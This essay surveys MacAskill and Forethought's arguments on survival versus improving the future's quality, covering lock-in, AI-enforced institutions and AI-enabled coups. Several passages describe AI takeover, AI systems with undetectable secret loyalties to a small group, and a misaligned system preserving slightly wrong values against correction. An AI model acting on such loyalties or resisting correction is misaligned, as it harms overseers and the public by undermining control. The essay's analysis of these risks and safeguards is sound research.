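One objection is that division among very many groups would support Dichotomy instead. If each group's part of the future is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100, a single group's result typically differs from the average of 50 by about 29 points. With 10,000 independent groups of equal size, the overall value typically differs from 50 by only 0.3. Nearly all surviving futures would then have about the same value, so surviving until the division would matter most. Improving one group's part from 0 to 100 would raise the overall value by only 0.01 points.

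However, averaging removes only differences that are independent of one another. If all the groups inherit the same constitution or rely on similar AI advisers, a flaw in either could affect all of them. A reform that made every group one point better would make the whole future one point better, whether there were ten groups or 10,000. The objection is therefore a good reason not to focus on a single small group, but it doesn't rule out improving something all the groups will share.

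### Whether to seek power

Forethought argues that other people's failure to converge on your values wouldn't mean you should gain as much power as possible for yourself. It compares a world where almost nobody converges with one where many humans, AI systems and aliens would. It considers the intermediate view, that humans would converge with each other but not with AI systems or aliens, less plausible. If convergence requires reaching a very narrow set of values, shared human preferences aren't specific enough to lead everyone to them. Something about morality itself would have to do so, and it could lead AI systems and aliens to the same values.

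Suppose almost nobody converges, you hold a billionth of the world's power, and the future will be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if you held all the power. Increasing your power a hundredfold could raise this to about a millionth. If there is instead broad convergence, and Surviving is 80% and Flourishing 10%, you could gain as much by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000. Forethought thinks someone who devoted their life to the problem could do better than that.

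This comparison doesn't settle what someone should do if they think broad convergence is extremely unlikely, since they would have to discount its benefits accordingly. It also treats a given fraction of the best future as equally valuable in both worlds. MacAskill thinks more is at stake if there is broad convergence, because he would then be more likely to care, on reflection, about what happens on a cosmic scale. Forethought calls this reason much more debatable.

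## Whether present choices can have lasting effects on quality

If surviving societies won't reliably correct their own mistakes, we might try to set them on a better course now. But someone who puts survival first can reply that it is the only thing about the distant future we can influence, because no other improvement we make will last. Extinction is permanent, whereas constitutions, religions and empires change or disappear, and a reform that seems momentous today may make no difference in a million years.

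### The washing-out objection

Suppose civilisation will last a billion years and a reform makes it 5% better for the first thousand. The reform adds 5% of a millionth of the future's value, about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by five in a hundred million. Even a thousand years is a generous assumption. If a social arrangement has a 1% chance of ending each year, it lasts about a century on average and has only a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

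The philosopher David Thorstad develops this kind of doubt in *The Scope of Longtermism*. Harris, in *Summary*, a short guide to Thorstad's paper, lists three reasons why long-term effects rarely decide what we should do:

- Rapid diminution: the effects of an action may fade quickly.
- Washing out: the effects may persist, but we may be unable to predict them. A reply to Thorstad in the forum discussion *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* describes these as good and bad effects that cancel out in expectation.
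- Option unawareness: some available action may have excellent long-term effects, but we may fail to recognise it.

People often use "washing out" for two different things: fading and cancelling. Helping a stranger across the road, Greaves's example, may have effects that last as long as humanity does, but nobody can tell whether they are good or bad. An effect gives us a reason to act for the sake of the distant future only if it lasts and we can predict whether it is good.

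Thorstad's argument allows for special cases, and preventing extinction is the usual example. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, also discuss influencing which persistent state civilisation enters if it survives. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* calls these "attractor states", because a civilisation that enters one tends to stay there. We can prefer one attractor state to another without forecasting the next million years in detail, and civilisation could enter some of them soon.

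MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that events in our lifetimes could have lasting effects on how good the future is. He looks for effects that might easily not have happened, that will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the distant future to be. These effects don't have to be certain to last. If civilisation lasts a billion years, a reform that makes it 5% better and has a 1% chance of lasting the whole time adds 0.05% of the future's value in expectation. That is ten thousand times as much as the same reform would add if it were certain to last a thousand years and then end.

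### Whether extinction is a special case

MacAskill also doubts that preventing extinction avoids the problem of prediction, because others might replace us, as he and Trammell argued. If another species and an alien civilisation each have an independent 50% chance of replacing us, and would on average be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is worth 75% less than it seems. To decide whether preventing extinction is worth anything, we have to compare our civilisation with the ones that might replace it.

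The same is true of AI takeover. An AI system that disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation. If we can't predict which civilisations are better, concern for the distant future gives us no reason to prevent a takeover. People who think a takeover would be bad in the long term already accept that an event this century could predictably lower the future's quality. MacAskill sees no strong reason why they should then refuse to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

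There may be such a reason, because some comparisons are easier than others. Someone could be confident that humans would do better than an AI system with arbitrary goals, but have no idea which country would do better over a million years. MacAskill replies that futures under human control also vary dramatically in value. That variation raises the stakes of choosing between them, but doesn't help us tell which is better.

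### What ended past regimes

Few past institutions have lasted, which seems to support the sceptic. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that the main causes of past instability could disappear if people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

| Cause of change | Example | What could remove it |
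|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Nazi Germany, the "Thousand-Year Reich", lost a world war after 12 years | A world government |
| Ageing and death | The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of gods other than Aten, but the old religion returned after he died | Longer lives, or AI systems that don't age |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent |
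| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI systems that replace the soldiers |

Removing only one of these causes might make little difference. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Dictators would still face wars and coups.

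MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows that past change is compatible with future stability. We know that friction will stop the ball, but people disagree about whether anything similar will happen to civilisation.

He also thinks that some past events have had lasting effects. Before the industrial revolution, an early invention could bring forward all later technological progress and make every following generation richer. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. These examples show that effects can last for centuries, but not that they can last for millions of years. The benefit of an early invention should shrink once technology is mature,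 because by then later inventors would have reached the same level of technology without it.

### Institutions that AI systems enforce

Suppose that a single country, company or alliance dominates the world after the development of AGI and wants to make its constitution permanent. Forethought describes how it could do this:

1. It builds an AGI system that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
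2. It gives this system control of the country, or designs all military and police AI systems to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to it.
3. It stores copies of the system in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the versions in use still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to a court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the American constitution means. Two countries could make a treaty binding in a similar way, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AI systems would uphold it.

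The plan requires the dominant power to store its goals without errors, and Finnveden and colleagues explain how digital error correction can do this. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit (a 0 or a 1) and use the value that most of them share. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. The same method works for computation. To keep the overall chance of error constant over w operations, an institution needs extra hardware roughly in proportion to log w, so the total work grows as w log w, which is manageable even for enormous computations.

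This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a data centre would destroy every copy inside it. The institution would therefore have to keep copies far apart and replace any that it lost. The natural disasters that most threaten civilisation do so by blocking sunlight with dust for a few years, which AI systems could survive if they had other sources of energy. An institution would have to move into space to survive after the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

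The plan also requires a solution to the alignment problem, which researchers don't yet have. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would need to solve only a fairly easy version. Its AI systems would need to be only about as capable as humans, and it could spend years testing them because it could stop anyone else from using faster but less reliable ones. If people never solve even this version, the authors expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, unless people agree not to build them. Society would then be unlikely to continue much as it is now.

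### Whether the goals would stay fixed

Error correction protects an AI system's goals from damage, but not from changes that come from learning. A system that runs a country has to learn from new evidence. It should change its instrumental aims, which it pursues only as means to something else, when it finds better means. But if its final goals are mixed up with its other habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning might change those goals too.

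The concepts that define the goal could also shift. A system with the goal of preserving democracy might have to decide whether a person who makes a thousand digital copies of herself gets a thousand votes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could handle such cases by starting a fresh copy of the original system and giving it only the information it needs. Several copies could receive the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. Less informed copies could supervise more informed ones, and the institution could inspect a system's internal workings for signs of doubt about its original principles.

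Majority votes among the copies would remove random drift, as they remove random errors in storage. They wouldn't help if the same argument persuaded every copy. The institution would then have to decide whether its systems had gone wrong or learned something. If it feared change enough, it could keep the systems away from the argument, ban philosophy or stop technological progress.

Another objection is that rational agents sometimes have good reason to act at random, so fixed goals wouldn't make the future predictable. For example, the defenders of a star system might move their resources unpredictably to stop an enemy from targeting them, but their goal would stay the same. Randomness would undermine a prediction about the future's value only if it determined something important, such as which of two rivals ended up with most of the galaxies.

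Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption are solid, but are less sure that goals would stay stable. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by giving up growth and new ideas. Setting aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

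The methods are therefore most reliable for institutions that are willing to stop reconsidering their values. An institution that continued to study ethics might come to agree with others that started from very different values, and its original values would then matter less. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could also resist every change except those it endorsed, such as changes resulting from votes or moral reflection. This would protect a good process, but nobody could be sure where it would lead.

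### Rulers and populations whose values stay the same

Forethought also describes how values could persist without a written constitution. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto computers in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who preferred to die could choose the values of their successors. They could also design a population that sincerely supported the regime, so they wouldn't need to spy on anyone.

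This could make values permanent in free societies too. According to a saying based on the physicist Max Planck's views, science advances one funeral at a time, because older scientists rarely change their minds. MacAskill thinks moral progress might work the same way. If parents and companies could give new minds the moral views of the day, generational turnover would no longer bring moral progress. People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot could choose a faith that no evidence could shake, and social pressure might lead many others to make their moral convictions equally unshakeable.

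A commenter on Forethought's post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* argued that designing new beings and modifying oneself would make society less stable, not more, because competition would favour those who could still change over those who had fixed their values. This is a good objection as long as many groups are competing on roughly equal terms, since a group that had made itself unable to reconsider a bad strategy could easily lose to one that hadn't.

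However, a group can fix its final goals and stay flexible about how to achieve them. With well-aligned AI systems, groups with very different goals might be equally good at gathering resources, so competition wouldn't favour any particular goal. Finnveden and colleagues add that once a coalition dominates the world, a new technology is unlikely to let a powerless group overthrow it. Competition is therefore more likely to erode values before any coalition is dominant, or when the values themselves put a group at a disadvantage, as a refusal to use powerful technologies would.

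### Space settlement

Competition could also weaken if territory became much easier to defend than to conquer. MacAskill thinks this is probably true of star systems, though he isn't confident. An attacker would have to send forces across many light-years, and the defenders could probably see them coming. The attacker would know only where its targets had been years earlier. Defenders could surround their system with a cloud of dust, since hitting even a speck near light speed causes a powerful explosion. They could also threaten to destroy everything worth taking.

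If this is right, groups could keep whatever they received in the first division of space. An auction, for example, would give a lasting advantage to whoever was richest at the time. A group could later trade or give away its star systems, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first. The first division might also happen early. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies we could reach.

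On Earth, defenders' advantages have always been temporary. New weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches, for example. To hold their territory permanently, defenders in space would have to keep their advantage until technology was mature. Even then, ideas could spread between star systems and change how people used those systems, as MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote. Secure borders would therefore make each group's share of space permanent, but not its values, unless some other mechanism fixed those too.

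### Lock-in escape velocity

People might not need any of these technologies to start making their power permanent. Forethought imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, then use those to secure another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended their life expectancy faster than they aged.

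If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the regime has a 35% chance of completing ten steps, which takes about 10,000 years, and a 6% chance of completing 27, which takes more than a billion years. It will almost certainly fall eventually. But if the risk of failure halves at every step, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

In general, if h(t) is the risk of collapse per year at time t, the chance of lasting beyond time T is

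exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The chance of lasting forever is above zero only if the integral stays finite as T grows, so h has to fall faster than 1/t. In the example with a constant 90% chance of success, h falls about as fast as 1/t, which is slightly too slow. A small risk that nobody can reduce, such as an attack by aliens, would also end every regime eventually, but a risk of one in a trillion per year would hardly matter over a billion years.

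Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that stabilisation could be gradual. A dominant group wouldn't have to commit all the resources, develop all the technology or decide exactly what to make permanent at the start. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may turn out to have begun such a process. If the country leads the development of superintelligent AI, and AI systems then enforce institutions based on its liberal ideas, an 18th-century document could shape the distant future.

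### How likely lock-in is this century

*Beyond Existential Risk* claims that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. It defines lock-in as civilisation entering a state, or starting to move towards one, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in differently, as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about some important feature of the long-term future. They count human extinction as an example, so the claim would be trivially true on their definition. The claim is a judgement, and the paper gives no numerical estimate for it. It may be a modest one, since the forecasts that Forethought cites put the chance of extinction this century at only 1–4%.

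The case for the claim begins with the arrival of AGI. Forethought cites forecasts on Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. MacAskill also thinks that there is more than a one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up further progress in AI, will begin within ten years. He gives several reasons why permanent institutions might follow:

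- A small lead could quickly grow into a decisive advantage, leaving one country or alliance dominant.
- Rulers would want surveillance and other controls to deal with dangerous new technologies, and these would also protect their own power.
- Longer lives would give rulers a selfish reason to hold on to power, even if they didn't care what happened after their deaths.
- People with power have often tried to entrench it, and any group could fear that a rival would make its own values permanent first.

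According to MacAskill's summary, *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group gain control. AI systems could be loyal to one leader rather than to an institution, they could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or the group could have exclusive access to systems that are good at strategy, cyber-warfare or weapons development. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate, and loyal AI systems would remove that restraint.

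People could also lose influence gradually, without a coup. MacAskill warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once their governments no longer need human workers and soldiers. Citizens would then find it harder to regain power, but the loss wouldn't necessarily be permanent, because rival countries or divisions among the rulers could still bring change. Some outcomes can be permanent even without a ruler, as in Bostrom's example of factions that can never reunite.

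There is also a more general argument that civilisation will eventually become stable. If it has a constant chance of entering a permanent state each year, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. At 0.1% per year, the chance is nearly 100% within 10,000 years but only about 10% within a century. The argument therefore gives little support to the claim about this century, which depends mainly on forecasts of AI and of what powerful people will do with it.

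MacAskill estimates that the expected variance of the future's value, a measure of our uncertainty about it, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to events other than extinction or AI takeover. His other views partly explain this. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 0. Learning whether we survive would then remove only about 2% of the variance, because nearly all the uncertainty is about which surviving future we get. If every surviving future were worth 10, learning whether we survive would remove all of it.

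### Predicting whether a lasting effect is good

Many of these mechanisms show that an effect could last, but not that anyone could predict its value. Suppose a treaty would permanently make the future either ten points better or ten points worse. Signing it adds nothing in expectation if both outcomes are equally likely, but it adds one point if we can be 55% confident that it will help. Even weak evidence about whether an effect will be good or bad is therefore valuable when the effect is permanent.

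We can predict the value of some lock-ins better than others. A permanent dictatorship under a cruel ruler would be bad on almost any moral view. It is much harder to say whether auctioning star systems would lead to a better future than dividing them equally, or which country's constitution would work best for digital minds. In reply to Forethought, Cotton-Barratt suggested that most harmful lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes. If he is right, the lasting effects we can judge most confidently may mostly be ones we should already prevent under Maxipok.

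## What can be done, and how it compares with preventing extinction

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that the problem may be intractable. Even if most futures in which humanity survives fall permanently short of what was possible, people should work on something else if they can't change that. His essay *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes about a dozen kinds of action, but he hasn't vetted them deeply and expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful.

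Some proposals would postpone decisions that could become permanent, and others would try to improve those decisions. The table lists the main proposals.

| Aim | Proposal | What people could do now |
|---|---|---|
| Keep options open | Prevent autocracy after advanced AI | Require AI systems to obey the law, and buy military AI from several suppliers |
| Keep options open | Limit early claims in space | Make claims beyond the solar system depend on international agreement |
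| Keep options open | Make new commitments temporary | Let major laws and treaties lapse after, say, 20 years unless renewed |
| Keep options open | Slow the intelligence explosion | Agree on yearly limits for new chips or power stations |
| Steer | Give AI systems good values | Study which character traits training can instil |
| Steer | Settle the rights of digital beings | Start discussing economic and political rights |
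| Steer | Improve collective decisions | Adopt better voting methods and use AI to inform voters |

To judge how tractable this work is, it helps to follow a few of the proposals from the first step to the distant future.

### Preventing an AI-enabled coup

To prevent the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, MacAskill proposes measures such as AI systems that refuse to help and tests that could reveal secret loyalties. Such a safeguard improves the distant future only if developers and armed forces adopt it, insiders who know how it works can't get around it, and it stops a takeover that would otherwise have succeeded and lasted. The people who keep their share of power must also use that power better than the usurper would have.

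Safeguards are most likely to fail at adoption, because they often restrain the people who would have to accept them. MacAskill wants security strict enough to limit how even senior executives can use their company's models, but those executives usually decide how strict the security is. A government could overrule them, though it may want loyal AI systems of its own. But nearly everyone outside the plot would lose from a coup, so campaigners can expect allies. Many people already work against autocracy, but as of 2025 very few worked on this route to it. Besides the three authors, they included Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who study how to design AI agents that obey human laws.

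MacAskill also raises a doubt about the last link. In his and Moorhouse's model, where the factors that make a future good multiply together, one ruler who gets everything right achieves far more than many decision-makers who each get something wrong. A single decision-maker might therefore be better in expectation, even if slightly worse on each question. MacAskill finds this intriguing but urges caution, given the terrible record of centralised power. The model also assumes that the ruler is as likely to do well as badly on every factor, which is optimistic about someone who has just seized power.

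### Limiting early claims in space

Nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that whoever reaches them first will keep them. A 2015 US law already lets American companies own what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. MacAskill credits Toby Ord with the idea of adding a clause to new space laws and treaties that would bar anyone from traveling beyond the solar system, or claiming anything there, without international agreement. Governments might accept this clause with little resistance, because they seem to regard very rapid expansion into space as extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

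The clause then has to stay in force until expansion is possible, and the leading power has to obey it. Countries have to use the delay to agree on a better division of space than they would otherwise have made, and that division has to last.

The main problem with the clause is getting countries to obey it. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of it could outgrow every rival without fighting. Governments might sign the clause today because they don't expect to give anything up, so their signatures would be weak evidence that they would comply once they had something to lose. The clause could still help if the leading powers all preferred to hold back and needed an agreed rule. Large projects in space are hard to hide, so each country could see whether the others were complying.

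Few people work on space governance at this scale, so an advocate would need to persuade only a small community of experts. But MacAskill expects that politicians will probably take an interest only a few years before widespread settlement begins.

### Giving AI systems good values

Much AI safety research aims to make AI systems correctable, so that people can stop or change them, or to control them, so that they can't do harm even if they try. Value-alignment aims instead for systems that want to do good. MacAskill thinks concern for the quality of the future makes value-alignment more important in two situations. While humans remain in charge, AI advisers with moral character could push back against a leader's narrow self-interest, as good human advisers do. If AI systems take over, ones that care even a little about humanity might leave people a flourishing society on Earth and use the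 rest of the universe for something better than making paperclips.

Advice from AI systems can improve the future only if researchers learn how to instil good character, companies want it in their products, and powerful people listen. MacAskill doubts that companies will want it. He would like AI systems to be uncertain about ethics and to aim at whatever is best, but such systems might say controversial things, and companies prefer predictable moral judgements that stay close to the status quo. Strong values could also make a system harder to correct. If AI systems take over, the first condition has probably not been met. MacAskill admits in a footnote that developers who failed badly enough to allow a takeover have probably also failed to give their systems good values.

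He suggests teaching AI systems a good way of forming moral beliefs instead of a fixed set of them. A slightly faulty method might correct itself, while a system with slightly wrong values will probably try to preserve them. Finnveden has outlined research on this, including experiments on which "personality traits" people can easily influence and theoretical work on which traits they would prefer a misaligned system to have. Researchers can start the experiments on existing AI systems, so this proposal is easier to begin than most of the others.

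### Digital rights, temporary laws and voting

People who want to secure good treatment for digital beings don't yet know which rights to ask for, and MacAskill has no good answer either. Most discussion has been about whether AI systems are conscious and how to protect their welfare, and by 2025 Anthropic had hired staff to work on these questions. Fewer people study economic and political rights for AI systems, though Carl Shulman and Bostrom have written about sharing the world with digital minds, and Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have written about AI rights as a way to keep humans safe. MacAskill fears that companies will train AI systems not to ask for rights so that the companies can keep owning them. But granting too many rights too early could make humans more likely to lose control.

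Temporary commitments suit cases like this, where nobody knows the right rule. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements opened after five years, and those agreements came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped bring in countries other than the United States. With temporary laws, though, groups might spend enormous resources competing for influence whenever one came up for renewal.

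The history of voting methods raises doubts about tractability because it suggests that good ideas alone aren't enough. Researchers have known for decades of better methods than the usual one, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Yet MacAskill knows of no major institution that has applied this research to a significant degree. One obstacle is that changing the voting method changes who holds power.

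### Estimates of neglectedness and tractability

In their supplement *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, counting both money and skilled labour. They argue that most people don't want to die, so spending on survival should grow as the dangers become clearer. The United States government values a statistical life at about $10 million. By that standard, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Nobody expects them to spend that much, but MacAskill and Trammell see no comparable demand for making good use of distant galaxies.

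In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum, Christopher Clay and Toby Tremlett objected to this use of the figure. Tremlett pointed out that departments use it to assess much smaller choices, so it may not apply to extinction. This is a good reason to distrust the trillion-dollar estimate, but people still care more about staying alive than about other galaxies.

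MacAskill and Trammell guess that improving quality is also 10 to 100 times less tractable than preventing extinction. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or build bunkers, but most proposals on quality need new laws, often international ones. The lack of public interest that makes the work neglected also makes it harder, and some people will oppose it out of self-interest. Many of the issues will arise only after AI has advanced much further. By then, AI systems may be doing most of the research, so early human work could be irrelevant. New fields take years to develop, so the most neglected work looks more promising if AGI is at least three years away.

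They conclude that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out. They estimate that the quality problem has around 100 times the scale of the survival problem, so multiplying their estimates would make an extra hour or pound spent on quality 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as one spent on survival. However, they claim only that the two have comparable priority. Given their estimates of scale and neglectedness, quality would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable than survival for work on the two to be equally valuable.

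One argument is that problems rarely differ greatly in tractability. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. If a problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Problems this hard usually have an obvious obstacle, such as the lack of any plan of attack.

However, the argument assumes that extra work moves things in the right direction. If a project has a probability p of helping and otherwise does equal harm, its expected benefit is 2p − 1 times the size of its effect. This is a tenth of the effect if p is 55% and a hundredth if p is 50.5%, so doubts about direction could account for all of their discount. At 50.05% it is a thousandth, which is enough to make work on survival equally valuable at the lower end of the range. Someone who can barely tell which way a space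 treaty would push the future should therefore regard work on it as far less tractable than MacAskill and Trammell do, but the same doubt doesn't apply to preventing a coup if they are confident that it would be a disaster.

MacAskill and Trammell are most impressed by the comparison with AI safety. Ten years earlier, they had thought work on AI takeover was close to hopeless, and there was almost nowhere to do it. Then research clarified the problem, machine learning advanced, and people founded dozens of organisations. This is good evidence that an obscure field can grow, but weaker evidence of tractability, because a field can employ many people without reducing the risk much. MacAskill and Trammell may also remember AI safety because it grew, and forget fields that didn't.

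### A threshold of 0.1%

*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that people who care about the long term tackle "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. They can then choose problems without first deciding whether each one concerns survival or quality. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, decisions meet this threshold if they change Surviving by at least 0.08 percentage points or Flourishing by at least 0.01. The paper suggests that digital rights, space governance and the institutions in place when AGI arrives could all qualify.

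The threshold measures how much is at stake in the decisions, not how much one more person could influence them, which can be much less. Suppose that the space clause would make the future 5% better if all five links in its chain held: adoption, survival, obedience, a better division and permanence. If each link has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have, campaigning for the clause improves the future by about 0.16% in expectation. If each has a 30% chance, this falls to 0.012%. Few people could say which estimate is closer to the truth, so the threshold is more useful for setting aside small problems than for ranking large ones.

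### Objections to shaping the future's values

One worry is that values will drift and undo any improvement. When Mogensen raised this in Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill answered that he considers lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction. He expects most lasting effects to be indirect, as when a decision about digital rights today influences a later event that locks in those rights. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, but he hadn't thought about it much. A voter in the Forum's *Discussion Thread* asked for an example of future-focused work from 20 years ago that still matters. Early AI safety research is an obvious candidate, but most of the people who did it were trying to prevent a catastrophe.

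Another worry is that the work is a contest over who gets what. A different voter pointed out that if utilitarians capture 5% more of the universe, everyone else gets 5% less. Tyler John, a grantmaker who took part in the symposium, suggested that trajectory changes are "just longterm power grabs" by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified.

MacAskill takes this objection seriously and cites Christiano's 2013 post *Against moral advocacy* for two of the arguments behind it. The practical one is that people achieve more when they pursue goals that others share. The other is that if you had to choose without knowing whose values you would turn out to have, you would want to increase the total rather than any one group's share. MacAskill thinks people should often act as if they were in that position. He recommends giving power to others instead of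 yourself, and seeking influence in ways that work better if you are right, such as public argument. But he notes that abolitionists and campaigners for women's votes had to spend decades building their own influence.

The objection applies most strongly to spreading a particular morality and least to preventing a coup, which benefits almost everyone. Moral circle expansion is harder to judge because it competes with other people's values, but on behalf of beings who would have no part in any bargain.

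People who try to shape the future may also make their own errors permanent. One voter preferred to work on extinction because visions of the future that would have seemed fine a century ago would probably seem bad now. MacAskill adds that gaining power might change what people want, and that they may be wrong about who can be trusted with it.

Someone who accepts these objections could instead build up money, skills and organisations that people can direct once they know more. MacAskill and Trammell similarly advise many readers to save money or gain career experience until the field offers more to do. This avoids committing to a moral view too early. But whoever inherits these resources may use them for something else, and they won't help if the important decisions come before anyone has used them.

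### Viatopia

MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to any particular vision of the ideal future. He proposes aiming for viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Such a society would probably have very little existential risk and many different moral views. It would keep many possible futures open and make its major decisions through careful reflection. Two candidates are Ord's Long Reflection and a "grand bargain" that divides the universe between different value systems, though MacAskill leaves open whether either would qualify.

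Viatopia deals best with the worry about permanent errors, because a society that keeps reconsidering its values can correct our mistakes. It also makes the contest less bitter, since people can support open debate without agreeing on what it should conclude. But it doesn't end the contest, because a ruler would have to give up power, and a believer who is already sure how everyone should live would gain little from centuries of reflection. Cremer and Kemp's objection to the Long Reflection applies here too, because people have to decide which options are too terrible to keep open.

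The worry about drift is harder to escape. For viatopia to last long enough to work, somebody has to stop groups from grabbing space or seizing power. Its members would therefore need to make some rules very durable, and those rules might be wrong. Success is also part of the definition of viatopia, so we can't use the definition to identify which societies would succeed. A society that looked open wouldn't have been a viatopia if its people reflected for centuries and then did what they had always wanted.

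Much of the work that could bring viatopia closer amounts to preventing extinction. A voter in the *Discussion Thread* suspected that this is mostly true of work that allows for moral progress and avoids lock-in, but that is too strong, since a world can avoid extinction and still have a dictator.

### Where the two aims coincide and where they conflict

Some AI alignment research can both prevent an AI system from killing everyone and improve what it does with the universe if it takes over without killing everyone. Paying AI systems for their work might make them less inclined to seize power, and would also set a good precedent if they turn out to matter morally. Preventing pandemics and nuclear wars also improves the future's prospects, even when they wouldn't cause extinction. MacAskill expects survivors of such a disaster to be less trusting and less open-minded, and such disasters are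 far more likely than ones that cause extinction.

The two aims can also conflict. Worldwide surveillance or a strong world government could stop a terrorist from releasing a lethal virus, but could also help a dictator stay in power. Some plans for AI involve the same trade-off. A country or project with a secure lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment, but it might also end up ruling the world. Concern for quality therefore makes MacAskill less keen on building superintelligence through a single project. He also worries that people who fear misaligned AI will give helpful, well-meaning AI systems too little influence over major decisions.

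These conflicts matter most to people who design policies, and may seldom arise for someone choosing a career or a charity. *jackva's quick takes* objects to any public debate of the question, because few projects predictably serve only one of the two aims.

### The Existential Choices Debate Week

The debate that jackva objected to took place on the EA Forum from 17 to 23 March 2025. The statement was that extra work does more good if it lowers "the chance of our extinction" than if it makes the futures in which we survive more valuable. Any Forum user could place an avatar on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and attach a comment (Tremlett 2025, *Announcing*). MacAskill, Mogensen and John answered questions in the symposium alongside Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, and Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a worldwide pause in AI development. *Best of*, the Forum's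 round-up of the week, shows the final vote as a picture but gives no totals.

Even an exact count would be weak evidence about which aim deserves priority. The voters were volunteers from one small community, and many of them understood the question differently. A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so an AI system that killed all humans and built its own civilisation wouldn't have caused extinction. MacAskill pointed out, in a clarification reproduced on the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* page, that most AI safety work therefore counted as improving futures where "we" survive. One voter decided to ignore the footnote. When another followed it, a reader asked him whether he had the scale backwards.

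Tremlett later said that a civilisation of unconscious machines should count as extinction, which brought a moral judgement into the definition. Someone replied that people might never agree on which machines were unconscious.

Voters also gave similar answers for opposite reasons. Some disagreed with the statement because they hoped for a magnificent future, and others because they saw nothing wrong with extinction and wanted to prevent suffering. Forecasts in the symposium also differed widely. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century, as the footnote defined it, at much less than 1%. MacAskill gave 1–5% for passing the point of no return. Colbourn thought there was about a 90% chance that misaligned AI would wipe out the biosphere this century unless governments enforced a global moratorium.
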